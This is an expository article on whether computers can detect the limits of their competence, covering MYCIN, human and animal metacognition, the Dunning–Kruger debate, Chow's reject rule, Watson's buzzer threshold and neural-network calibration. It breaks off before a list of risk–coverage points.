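# Can computers tell when they have reached the limits of their competence?

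## The claim and the terms it needs

Computer programs that diagnose, classify, plan or converse do better on some cases than on others. A program recognises the limits of its competence if it can detect that a case lies outside the range it handles well, and then declines to answer, stops, or passes the case to someone else. Since at least the early 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have doubted that computers can do this. The doubt has persisted through several generations of technology, from hand-written rules to the neural networks behind today's chatbots.

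People who hold this view usually contrast algorithms with competent people. They say an algorithm performs well, sometimes better than a person, within the range its designers had in mind. Outside that range, it may keep producing output that is no longer reliable, or it may stall, meaning it halts without a result or keeps running without making progress. A competent person in the same position notices that something is wrong, slows down and asks for help.

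Suppose a hospital uses a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and every image in its training data came from an adult. One night a technician sends it the X-ray of a newborn. The program may label the image "pneumonia" with 98% confidence, just as it might label an adult's. Or a routine that checks incoming files may find dimensions it has no setting for, reject the file and stop, so that the image sits in a queue where nobody looks at it. A radiologist who rarely sees infants looks at the same image, realises that she is out of her depth and phones a colleague in paediatrics. On the sceptical view a program can only mislabel the image or stop, and the phone call takes a person. (The contrast flatters the radiologist somewhat, since people misjudge their own limits too.)

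### MYCIN and the brittle expert system

The best-known early statement of the claim is in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* by John McCarthy (1984), one of the founders of AI. Expert systems are programs that apply a large body of knowledge about one specialised area. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) attributed much of their success to this narrow focus, which was deliberate. McCarthy complained that hardly any expert systems had the common sense of an ordinary person. He said this lack made them "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually failed to recognise their own limitations.

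McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Through a series of questions, it collected the patient's name, sex and age, then suspected organisms, sites of infection, symptoms and laboratory results, and it ended by recommending a course of antibiotics. The program used a collection of rules, each with a pattern and an action. If a rule's pattern matched the facts in the program's database, it carried out the action; otherwise it tried another rule. This worked very well on the cases its designers intended. McCarthy reports that MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about level with experts in bacterial disease.

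But a fact that appeared in none of MYCIN's rules could not affect its advice. The program had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. If a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before the course was over. As McCarthy points out, MYCIN did not predict how a treatment would affect the patient, so it could not compare the speed of the drug with the speed of the disease.

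MYCIN returned "unrecognized response" for bacteria that doctors came to understand only after the program was finished, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease. This output corresponds to the rejected file, while the cholera advice corresponds to the mislabelled X-ray.

The refusal did less harm than bad advice would have, but it depended only on whether MYCIN had an entry for what the user typed. MYCIN had one for cholera bacteria, so nothing stopped it from giving advice in the more dangerous of the two cases. MYCIN also attached measures of uncertainty to its diagnoses, which McCarthy lists among its main innovations. These would not have helped with cholera either, because the user had already named the organism and the error was in the treatment, which the measures did not cover.

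The specialists McCarthy consulted disagreed about how much this mattered. Some thought that doctors could safely buy the program if somebody kept its database up to date. Others thought it was far from usable outside experiments because it did not know its own limitations. McCarthy said the answer depended partly on the doctor, who would presumably know that a cholera patient needs treatment for the diarrhoea as well. In the discussion that follows *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of his lecture, a questioner proposed that a patient is safe only if at least two of the three parties (program, physician and patient) have common sense. McCarthy replied that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed it too.

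So McCarthy did not think that every useful program must know its limits. A program can be useful without knowing them if its user reliably does. That condition gets harder to meet as the range of tasks widens and the user is less of an expert than the physicians MYCIN was built for. McCarthy also saw that a program needs knowledge to ask for help. He suggested that an advanced MYCIN might need to work out that a certain Dr. Smith knows about cholera because he specialises in tropical medicine.

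### Breadth as the proposed cure

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quoted McCarthy's passage when they argued for a decade-long project to build a huge database of everyday knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, described expert systems as operating on a high plateau of competence until they reach its edge, then falling off steeply. People fall off too, but their plateau is much broader and their fall more gradual, because they have layers of more general knowledge to fall back on. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, then the handbook, then switching it off and on. A program that diagnoses skin diseases has no such general knowledge, and might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles.

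*An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems* (Karp and Wilkins, 1989) noted that by the end of the 1980s critics often dismissed the whole first generation of expert systems for lacking behaviours such as a graceful decline in performance.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's remedy was to give programs more general knowledge and the ability to draw analogies from distant fields. This would let programs handle more cases and fail less abruptly beyond them, but it would not by itself make them warn users when they reached their limits. A program with a hundred times MYCIN's knowledge would still get some cases wrong, and users may find those cases harder to predict because no short document could list what the program covers. McCarthy's two complaints are therefore separate problems, since a narrow program might detect all of its limits while a very broad one might detect none.

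### Later statements from robotics and industry

Satyandra Gupta, a professor of mechanical engineering at the University of Maryland, applied the claim to commercial robotics in Robohub's *SMEs need robots that know their limitations and ask for help* (2015), where "SMEs" are small and medium-sized enterprises. A typical factory robot can pick up a part from a fixed location. If the part has shifted, the robot may knock it further away, jam the machinery that supplies the parts and shut down the whole production line. Gupta attributed this to the robot not knowing where the boundary between success and failure lies. Large factories work around the problem with custom hardware and exhaustive testing, which pay for themselves only when the same task is repeated a very large number of times.

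Gupta also described RoboSAM, a robot his students were building to pick parts out of mixed bins and call a remote human operator when it is unsure whether it can get hold of the right one. He gives no figures for how often it called when it should have, so RoboSAM shows that a robot can be designed to ask for help, but not how reliably it does so. That is still enough to refute the strongest version of the claim, that only a person can ask for help. A programmer can code the request in an afternoon, but it is hard to get the robot to estimate when it needs help.

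DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning, a funding programme to address the same gap, in *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019). Its reason was that autonomous systems could not report when a change in weather or lighting altered their performance. The programme manager, Jiangying Zhou, gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy in such conditions and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy, but from fewer than 100 attempts. The example separates how well a system performs under given conditions from how much experience supports the accuracy figure.

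Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, learn by predicting text and have much of the breadth that Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted. They still face the charge that they cannot tell when they have reached the limits of their competence. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, today's systems perform extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don't, and they lack a sense of when to be confident. Not all of the essay's evidence bears on the second point. It cites work by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems (some of the kiwis a boy picked were smaller than average) and found that every model they tested did substantially worse. This shows that the models of the time were brittle, but leaves open whether anything in them registered the difficulty. Chatbots' confident summaries of books that do not exist are more relevant,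 because their tone gave the reader no warning.

Researchers disagree about how absolute the failure is. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) takes the strictest position, that AI systems do not distinguish the areas where they are competent from those where they are unprepared. It argues that transformers, the type of network that underlies language models, follow fixed computational pathways that never assess whether their internal representations are adequate. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a fixed procedure can include a calculation of its own reliability, as MYCIN's did in a crude way for its diagnoses. Whether training has produced such a calculation inside a network has to be tested by experiment. *AI Awareness* (2025) credits current systems with rudimentary forms of self-monitoring, including some ability to evaluate and revise their own operations.

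### Terms

Part of this disagreement comes from loosely defined terms. Here, a system's *competence* means the range of cases on which its error rate stays below a tolerance its user sets. The user therefore partly decides where competence ends. A program that errs on 3% of adult X-rays is competent on them if its user accepts a 5% error rate, but not if its user accepts only 1%.

*Metacognition* is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) adds self-knowledge to the definition, including knowledge of one's limitations. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) describes metacognition more mechanically as a system's ability to model its own computations and use that model to improve later ones. When applied to machines, the term refers to a function and does not imply consciousness.

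*Monitoring* is estimating how likely one's own answer or plan is to be right. *Control* is using that estimate to decide whether to answer, continue, stop or ask. A system can have monitoring with little or no control. *AI Awareness* gives the example of a self-driving car with a subsystem that supervises operating parameters and reports errors but does nothing further about them.

*Confidence* is a system's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, whether engineers read it from the system's internals or the system states it in words. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of all the answers a well-calibrated system gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. *Abstention* is declining to answer, and *coverage* is the share of cases a system answers.

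Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse, but a small example shows the difference. Two X-ray programs read the same ten images, and each gets seven right and three wrong.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on each of the 7 right answers | 70% | 95% |
| Confidence on each of the 3 wrong answers | 70% | 90% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

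Program A is perfectly calibrated on these images because it reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time. But its confidence is useless for finding the three errors, since it is the same for every image. If the hospital has the program abstain when its confidence is below some cut-off, any cut-off up to 70% keeps all ten answers, and any higher one discards all ten.

Program B is badly calibrated, because its stated confidence is far higher than its record supports. But a cut-off at 92% keeps its seven right answers and drops its three wrong ones. Someone who has checked enough of its answers can also learn that its 90% means "probably wrong" and relabel the scale, at least for images like these. Relabelling can't separate Program A's right answers from its wrong ones, because Program A gives them all the same number.

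### Three questions

With these terms the old claim divides into three questions, and a system can do well on one of them and badly on another.

A program can detect that it is near its limit only if it has a signal to go on, meaning something inside it or in its output that differs, at least on average, between the cases it will get right and those it will get wrong. Program B has such a signal, but Program A does not. For work that takes many steps, the signal would have to distinguish slow progress from a stall. The halting problem in computability theory rules out a method that does this for every possible program.

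*Does the signal stay reliable on unfamiliar cases?* Developers test and adjust a system's confidence on the cases they have, which mostly resemble its training data. A warning would be most useful on an *out-of-distribution* input, one unlike the data the system learned from, but nobody has checked that the warning works there. Program B's cut-off came from ten images of adults. Neural networks often report high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, so the program might report 98% for the newborn's X-ray, and its answer would pass the cut-off.

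*Does the signal change what the system does?* A good estimate of failure doesn't help the patient if the program prints its answer regardless. Stopping may not be enough either, because a rejected X-ray sitting in a queue doesn't help the newborn. The radiologist passed the case to someone who could decide it, which is called *deferral*. To defer, a machine needs a rule that links the estimate to an action, and an available person who knows more about the case. Philosophers disagree on the separate question of whether a machine that managed all of this would be exercising judgement or only calculating well.

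## How people notice their limits and seek help

The radiologist who phones a colleague about the newborn's X-ray senses that her reading may be wrong, then acts on that sense. Psychologists often describe these two separate steps with a model that Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens published in 1990, which divides thinking into two levels. The object level does the task, here examining the image and recalling what infant lungs look like. The meta level keeps a rough picture of how that work is going. Monitoring passes information from the object level to the meta level, and control passes instructions back, such as to look again, to settle on an answer, or to stop and phone someone.

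Monitoring and control both start early in life. According to *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, two- and three-year-olds notice when they lack information and look for it, as other primates do.

People have to judge what they know from clues, because they have no index of their own memory to consult. One such judgment is the feeling of knowing, the sense that an answer is in memory although it hasn't come to mind. One clue is fluency, or how easily something comes to mind. Someone trying to name the capital of Australia may feel sure it is Sydney because that name comes to mind instantly, although the capital is Canberra. Another clue is familiarity with the subject. A keen reader of Australian history may feel that she must know who the third prime minister was, even if she never learned the name. A third clue is partial recall, as when a person keeps searching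 for a name because she remembers that it starts with C and has three syllables.

These clues are useful because they usually accompany real knowledge, but when they don't, they make people confidently wrong. Using them doesn't require much sophistication. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* gives an example of a simple rule that would improve an animal's results: if something doesn't come to mind easily, look for more information.

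### Separating insight from skill

Someone who rarely makes mistakes will look self-aware just by being confident all the time. To find out whether people can tell when they are wrong, researchers ask them to rate their confidence after every answer, then compare the ratings for right and wrong answers.

They often do this with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They start with the strictest cut-off, counting only answers rated "very certain", and work out what share of right answers and what share of wrong answers meet it. They plot the share of right answers on the vertical axis and the share of wrong answers on the horizontal axis, then lower the cut-off one step and repeat. As *HMeta-d* explains, a curve that bows sharply upwards means the ratings separate right from wrong answers well, while a curve near the diagonal means they hardly do.

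The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Of the two X-ray programs compared earlier, Program B would score a perfect 1, and Program A, which gave every image 70%, would score 0.5. *Measuring metacognitive performance* points out the advantage that the area doesn't depend on whether someone tends to give high or low ratings, so Program B's inflated percentages don't lower its score.

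The area depends on skill at the task. *How to measure metacognition* illustrates this with an extreme case. A person who guesses between two options gets about half of them right, but only by luck, so introspection cannot tell them which answers are right. A poor score may therefore reflect weak skill rather than weak insight.

A measure called meta-d′ deals with this. It builds on d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of skill at telling two things apart:

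d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A reader who reports pneumonia in 84% of sick patients and 16% of healthy ones has z values of about 1 and −1, so her d′ is about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an observer with perfect insight would need to produce the same pattern of confidence ratings. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, call the ratio meta-d′/d′ metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means the person's confidence draws on all the information behind her answers, and a lower ratio means it draws on only some of that information.

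The two imaginary readers below are equally good at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, but they differ in skill.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 84% | 69% |
| d′ (skill) | 2 | 1 |
| Says "sure" when right | 59% | 59% |
| Says "sure" when wrong | 36% | 36% |
| meta-d′ | 1 | 1 |
| meta-d′/d′ | 0.5 | 1 |

Reader B's confidence is as informative as his modest skill permits. Reader A's should be much more informative than it is. If she had perfect insight and were still sure of 59% of her right answers, she would be sure of only 14% of her wrong ones. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* notes that the ratio can exceed 1, for instance when someone picks up more information after answering.

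### Animals that opt out

Animals can't rate their confidence in words, so researchers let them skip hard questions and watch when they do. In *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming describes the pioneering case. The psychologist David Smith trained a dolphin named Natua to press one of two levers depending on whether a sound was high or low, and gave him a fish when he was right. A third lever swapped the trial for an easier one. Natua learned to press it only on the more difficult trials, and was more likely to press it the longer he had wavered between the other two.

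Natua might have learned this without feeling unsure. Sounds near the middle of the range earned him fewer fish, so he could have learned to treat them as a third category with its own lever. This is the associative objection, and it applies whenever the animal can perceive what makes a trial hard.

Memory tests are harder to explain this way, because an animal can't see or hear how well it remembers something. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment by Robert Hampton in which rhesus macaques saw a picture and had to pick it out again after a delay. On some trials they could skip the test and take a less tasty reward. They skipped more tests after long delays, which they could have done just by learning that they often fail after long waits. But *Towards a comparative science of emotion* adds that they were right more often on tests they had chosen to take than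 on tests they had to take. A monkey that went only by the length of the wait would do equally well on both after the same delay. The monkeys' choices must therefore have depended on the state of their memory, or on something closely tied to it, such as whether they had paid attention to the picture.

Macaques can also bet on their answers. Kornell, Son and Terrace showed them six pictures and then nine, one of which was a repeat from the first six. The monkey had to touch the repeat. It then chose between a small certain reward and a gamble that gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. The monkeys gambled more often after right answers than after errors.

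Other researchers have tried to rule out learned associations by switching animals to new tasks or withholding all rewards until the end of a set of trials. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports a consensus that low-level associative learning cannot fully explain the results, but says that none of the experimental designs entirely rules out other explanations. Capuchins, unlike macaques, did not show the ability.

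The objection matters more if the question is whether Natua, the dolphin, reflects on his own mind, because answering it requires ruling out every simpler explanation. If metacognition is defined by its function, the cue only has to come from the animal's own processing. A dolphin that presses the third lever because he notices himself wavering meets that definition, even if he learned to do so through fish rewards. Researchers have since adapted opt-out tests for language models, and the same objection applies there.

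### Learning to ask

An animal that opts out avoids a question. Asking for help also involves another individual. The asker has to notice that they need help, decide to ask, choose whom to ask and use the answer.

Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, adapted Hampton's design for 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and after 3 to 12 seconds the infant pointed to the box where it wanted to look. On some trials a curtain blocked the infant's view of the hiding, so it could only guess. Half of the infants learned during training that they could ask a parent for help instead of pointing. The parents of the other half did not respond.

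Infants who could ask for help were correct 66% of the time when they pointed, against 56% for infants who could not. Both groups pointed to the correct box on about the same share of all trials, but the group that could ask pointed to the wrong box less often, so these infants had mostly asked for help in place of making a mistake. If they had done better simply because playing with a parent is more fun, they should have pointed to the correct box on more trials. They asked more often when they had not seen the toy being hidden. When they had seen it, they asked more often after longer delays.

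Associative learning is a weaker explanation here than with animals, because each infant had at most two trials at each level of difficulty and did not ask for help more often as the session went on. Monitoring seems to start even earlier than asking for help. *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* reports that infants as young as 12 months can assess a decision after making it.

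Goupil's experiment suggests that asking for help does not come entirely naturally to people. Fifteen infants in the comparison group, who had not learned that help was available, turned to their parents at some point, but no more often on hard trials than on easy ones. Infants needed to learn that they could get help before they asked for it selectively. Even then, 14 of the 40 who had learned this never asked. These 14 scored 56%, no better than the comparison group, while the infants who asked scored 72%. Goupil and colleagues could not tell whether the 14 felt sure of themselves, misunderstood the task, or held back for some other reason.

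Slightly older children behave similarly. In *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* (Beran, Decker and colleagues, 2012), young children judged whether colours were more pink or more blue, and asked for help most often on the colours that were hardest to classify.

Whether people ask for help also depends on why they think something went wrong. Gweon and Schulz studied 16-month-olds who could not get a toy to work. The infants asked for help more often when the evidence suggested that they were doing something wrong than when it suggested that the toy was broken. An adult who misjudges the cause may waste a colleague's time on a faulty tool, or keep switching tools when the mistake is their own.

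Choosing whom to ask takes knowledge about other people. McCarthy recognized this when he imagined a program working out that Dr. Smith knows about cholera. *Development of strategic social information seeking* cites the psychologists Baldwin and Moses, who argue that an effective seeker should know what information she needs and who has it. Children show a basic version of this ability by their first birthday. In *I don't know but I know who to ask*, Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise found that 12-month-olds turned to the better-informed of the available adults, and only when they needed information.

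People who ask for help also have to use the answer well. *Impact of digitally acquired peer diagnostic input on diagnostic confidence*, a randomised trial with outpatient cases, found that input from peers raised clinicians' confidence in highly uncertain cases. Higher confidence helps the patient only if the peers are right, so a trial of this kind also needs to check whether the diagnoses are correct.

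### Physicians who don't ask

The sceptic contrasts computers with competent adults, and physicians should be a good example. Ashley Meyer, Hardeep Singh and colleagues tested 118 general internists in a 2013 study, which Meyer and Singh discuss in *Bold and Wrong*, a podcast from CRICO, the malpractice insurer of the Harvard medical community. Each physician diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They received each case in stages, starting with the patient's history, and after each stage they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10.

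The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was only slightly lower on the harder cases, at 6.4 compared with 7.2 on the easier ones. A rating of 6.4 need not mean "64% likely to be right", so the size of their overconfidence is uncertain, but this doesn't as easily explain why their confidence dropped so little.

Before seeing the definitive test results, the physicians could ask for further tests, second opinions, referrals or reference materials. The more confident they were, the fewer tests they requested. Singh summarized the result as "when physicians most needed help, they actually didn't seek it out." That is slightly too strong, because they requested more reference materials for the harder cases, but they generally did not turn to tests or colleagues more often. The study used only two easier and two harder cases,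 all on paper, so it doesn't show how often the same physicians would have informally asked a colleague for help at work.

Low confidence doesn't guarantee that people will ask for help either. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, medical residents rated the cases they got wrong as more complex than the ones they got right, and put more effort into them. But they wanted to consult extra resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the residents detected some of the difficulty through monitoring but made little use of it in control.

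Adults hold back from asking for help, but it is less clear why. The simplest reason is overconfidence, since a physician who feels sure sees no need to ask. Doctors also have incentives to seem sure. CRICO points out that a confident doctor reassures worried patients, and a junior doctor may worry that a question will make her look incompetent. Meyer also blames a lack of feedback. Weather forecasters constantly find out whether they were right and adjust their confidence, whereas a physician may send a difficult patient away and never hear what happened.

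### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999) that unskilled people overestimate their performance because they lack the knowledge they would need to recognise their mistakes. For example, a person who doesn't know a grammatical rule can't see that she has broken it. In four studies, Kruger and Dunning asked people to estimate how well they had done on tests of humour, grammar and logic. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd.

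The main criticism is that the pattern would appear even if everyone had equal insight. Suppose every student in a class guesses that they are at the 60th percentile. A student at the 12th overestimates herself by 48 points, and one at the 90th underestimates himself by 30. Real guesses vary, but they follow true performance only loosely and tend to be optimistic, which produces a milder version of the same pattern. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, also consider the ends of the scale, since someone at the very bottom can't guess too low. Another flaw is that the original studies used one test score both to sort people by skill and to calculate their errors. A person who was unlucky on the test landed in the bottom group and looked overconfident because of the same bad luck.

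Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, replied that the effect is smaller but still present when researchers sort people by a separate measure, such as their grades in earlier courses. He also cited a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation. Of the 36 who failed, 3 realised it before they saw a video of themselves and 17 afterwards. However, most students may assume that they passed, so the ones who failed could be wrong without having less insight than the others.

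His best evidence comes from *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021), in which Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths repeated two of the original studies with about 4,000 people each. A model in which weak performers are worse at judging whether each answer is right fitted the data better than a model without that assumption. McIntosh and Della Sala replied in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2022) that the improvement was slight, and that the two models looked the same once people were grouped into quarters by score, as in the usual graph.

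McIntosh and colleagues then tested the dual burden directly with meta-d′. They gave 151 students and graduates shape puzzles with two possible answers each. One batch measured skill, and participants rated their confidence after each puzzle in a separate batch of 90. Weaker performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but their ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was no lower than anyone else's. They were also less confident than strong performers, with an average rating of about 2.3 out of 4, the same as strong performers gave the puzzles they got wrong. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* found the same combination of poor discrimination and low confidence in a test of knowledge.

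The popular claim that incompetent people are especially sure of themselves has weak support. But both sides accept that less skilled people tend to be worse at detecting their own errors, so people monitor themselves worst on the tasks where they most need to. This second point matters more for the old claim about computers.

The two sides also agree on an exception, which is that low skill does come with high confidence when people apply the wrong rule. Asked what £100 becomes after 20 years at 5% compound interest, some people add £5 a year and confidently answer £200. The right answer is £265. MYCIN's cholera advice was also a confident mistake. People who have no rule to apply tend to know that they don't know the answer.

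### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test of people against machines would have to give both the same cases, with the same information about each, and include some cases that neither can handle. It would also have to record confidence for each case. Asking a radiologist how good she is at reading infant X-rays, or asking a chatbot a similar question, produces the kind of overall self-estimate that confused the Dunning–Kruger dispute.

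The comparison must also account for skill. If a program reads X-rays more accurately than a radiologist, its confidence will probably also separate right answers from wrong ones better, even if it uses its information less efficiently. Meta-d′/d′ corrects for this on tasks with two possible answers if the evidence roughly follows the assumed bell curves. For open-ended answers, researchers can compare areas under the ROC curve on sets of questions where the person and the program are about equally accurate.

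Practice with feedback also matters. Engineers can adjust a program's cut-off using thousands of cases with known answers, while Meyer's physicians may never have learned how their difficult cases turned out. Weather forecasters would be a fairer comparison because they regularly find out whether they were right. Speed can also decide the result. When IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, it calculated a confidence rating for each answer and used it to decide whether to press the buzzer. According to Scientific American, its advantage was that it calculated this rating faster than the champions could tell whether they knew the answer.

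To compare how people and programs ask for help, researchers need to give both a helper who will respond and let both know that the helper exists. The infants in Goupil's comparison group had neither, and they did not ask selectively. A program with no way to refer a case can't ask selectively either, whatever its confidence. The risks of asking should also be similar, because a person who risks embarrassment will ask less than a program that risks nothing. Besides counting requests, researchers have to count how often people and programs ask about cases they would have got right, because someone who asks about every case will ask about all the ones she would have got wrong.

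## Confidence scores and the rule for declining to answer

A program needs only a confidence score and a threshold to decide whether to answer. It monitors itself by calculating the score for its answer, and controls its response by giving the answer only if the score is above the threshold.

### Setting the threshold from costs

The standard rule for choosing a threshold comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned a loss to each outcome (an error, a rejection or a correct reading) and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss.

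Suppose a wrong reading of an X-ray costs a hospital 10 units, declining costs 1 unit of a radiologist's time, and a right reading costs nothing. If the program has probability p of being right, answering costs 10 × (1 − p) on average. That is less than 1 only when p is above 0.9, so the program should answer above 90% confidence and decline below it. In general:

threshold = 1 − (cost of declining ÷ cost of an error)

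This is Chow's rule. The table applies it to five X-rays.

| Confidence | Expected cost of answering | Cost of declining | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1 | 1 | Answer |
| 95% | 0.5 | 1 | Answer |
| 92% | 0.8 | 1 | Answer |
| 85% | 1.5 | 1 | Decline |
| 60% | 4.0 | 1 | Decline |

The average total penalty would be 6.9 units for answering all five and 5 for declining all five. Following the rule lowers it to 3.4. Most of the improvement over answering all five comes from declining the 60% case, which lowers the penalty by 3 units, while declining the 85% case lowers it by half a unit. Chow worked out the general relation between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the first rejections remove the most errors and later ones remove fewer and fewer.

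The penalty for declining can also vary by case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule that allows for this. If declining at 3 a.m. means waking a radiologist, with a penalty of 3 units, the threshold drops to 70% and the program should answer the 85% case.

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct, but *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that they only need to put each case on the right side of the threshold. An error near the threshold can therefore change the decision. If the program reports 92% but is right only 80% of the time, the average loss from answering is 2 units and it should have declined. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed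 a separate threshold for each class. A program that is overconfident only when it reports pneumonia could then have a higher threshold for pneumonia.

### Watson's buzzer

IBM's Watson used a threshold of this kind to decide when to buzz on *Jeopardy!*. A right answer adds the value of the clue to a player's score, a wrong one subtracts the same amount, and staying silent changes nothing. Buzzing therefore raises a player's expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) reports that Watson's threshold was close to 50% for most of the game.

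Watson's developers had not shown that 50% was the best confidence threshold for answering. Staying silent gives opponents a better chance to score, and later simulations favoured a lower threshold. But Watson was slightly overconfident at around 50%, and many of its wrong answers there revealed the right one to the other players. Tesauro and colleagues concluded that 50% may have been prudent.

Near the end of a game, winning matters more than the expected score, and the best confidence threshold can change sharply. In one simulated position, with a last clue worth $2,000 and opponents on $13,000 and $6,600, the threshold was 12% if Watson had just under $13,000 and 65% if it had just over. In a practice game, the best threshold fell to zero when Watson had $28,000, its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800, and the clue was worth $800. Players can bet their whole score in the final round, so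 a leader is safe only with more than double the second-placed player's score. A wrong answer would have left Watson with $27,200, which was still more than double $13,500. The second-placed player needed a right answer to stay in contention whether Watson missed or stayed silent. A right answer from Watson would have settled the game, so it risked nothing by making even a wild guess.

Watson's confidence in its answer could have been the same in all of these positions, since only the threshold depended on the state of the game.

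### Why raw confidence is often too high

A neural network that sorts images into categories first calculates a raw score for each label. A function called softmax turns these scores into percentages. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

probability of label k = exp(score of k) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all labels

If the scores are 4 for pneumonia, 1 for normal and 0 for a collapsed lung, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their total of 58.3 gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Engineers usually take the highest percentage as the program's confidence.

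Softmax only compares the labels with one another, so the percentages add up to 100 even if someone submits an X-ray of a foot. The formula doesn't ensure that answers given with 93.6% confidence are right 93.6% of the time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern networks were often much less accurate than their confidence implied.

Guo and colleagues' explanation starts with training, which reduces a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. The penalty is 0.105 when that probability is 90% and 0.010 when it is 99%. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the penalty by becoming more confident, but its accuracy on new images doesn't rise to match. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities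 became less realistic. Guo and colleagues found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, but they did not claim to have proved the cause.

They measured the problem with expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers. Suppose a program gives 60 answers at 95% confidence and gets 85% of them right, a gap of 10 points. It gives another 40 at 70% confidence and gets 65% right, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

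A low ECE doesn't mean the scores are useful. Program A has an ECE of zero, but it gives every X-ray the same confidence. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Program B gave 95% confidence to its seven right answers and 90% to its three wrong ones. Its ECE is 30.5 points if the two confidence levels are in separate groups and 23.5 points if they are in the same group.

On a test with 100 categories of small photographs, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5 points, while a much older 5-layer design had 4.9. Guo and colleagues cut the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.3 points with temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and confidence in pneumonia falls from 93.6% to 73.6%. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of images with known answers that the network did not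 train on.

Dividing by T keeps the labels for each image in the same order, so the program gives the same answers. With two labels, it also keeps the images in the same order of confidence, though with more labels two images can occasionally swap places. Temperature scaling can therefore make Chow's rule safer to use, but it would not help Program A.

### Measuring how well confidence sorts answers

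Researchers often measure discrimination with the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, which psychologists also use for people's confidence ratings. Suppose Program C also reads ten X-rays and gets seven right. Its confidence is 99%, 97%, 95%, 88%, 84%, 79% and 62% on the right answers, and 92%, 70% and 55% on the wrong ones. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence in 16 of the 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76.

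A hospital would also want to know how many errors remain at each cut-off. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among the answers that the program gives (the risk) against its coverage. These are some of the points for Program C:

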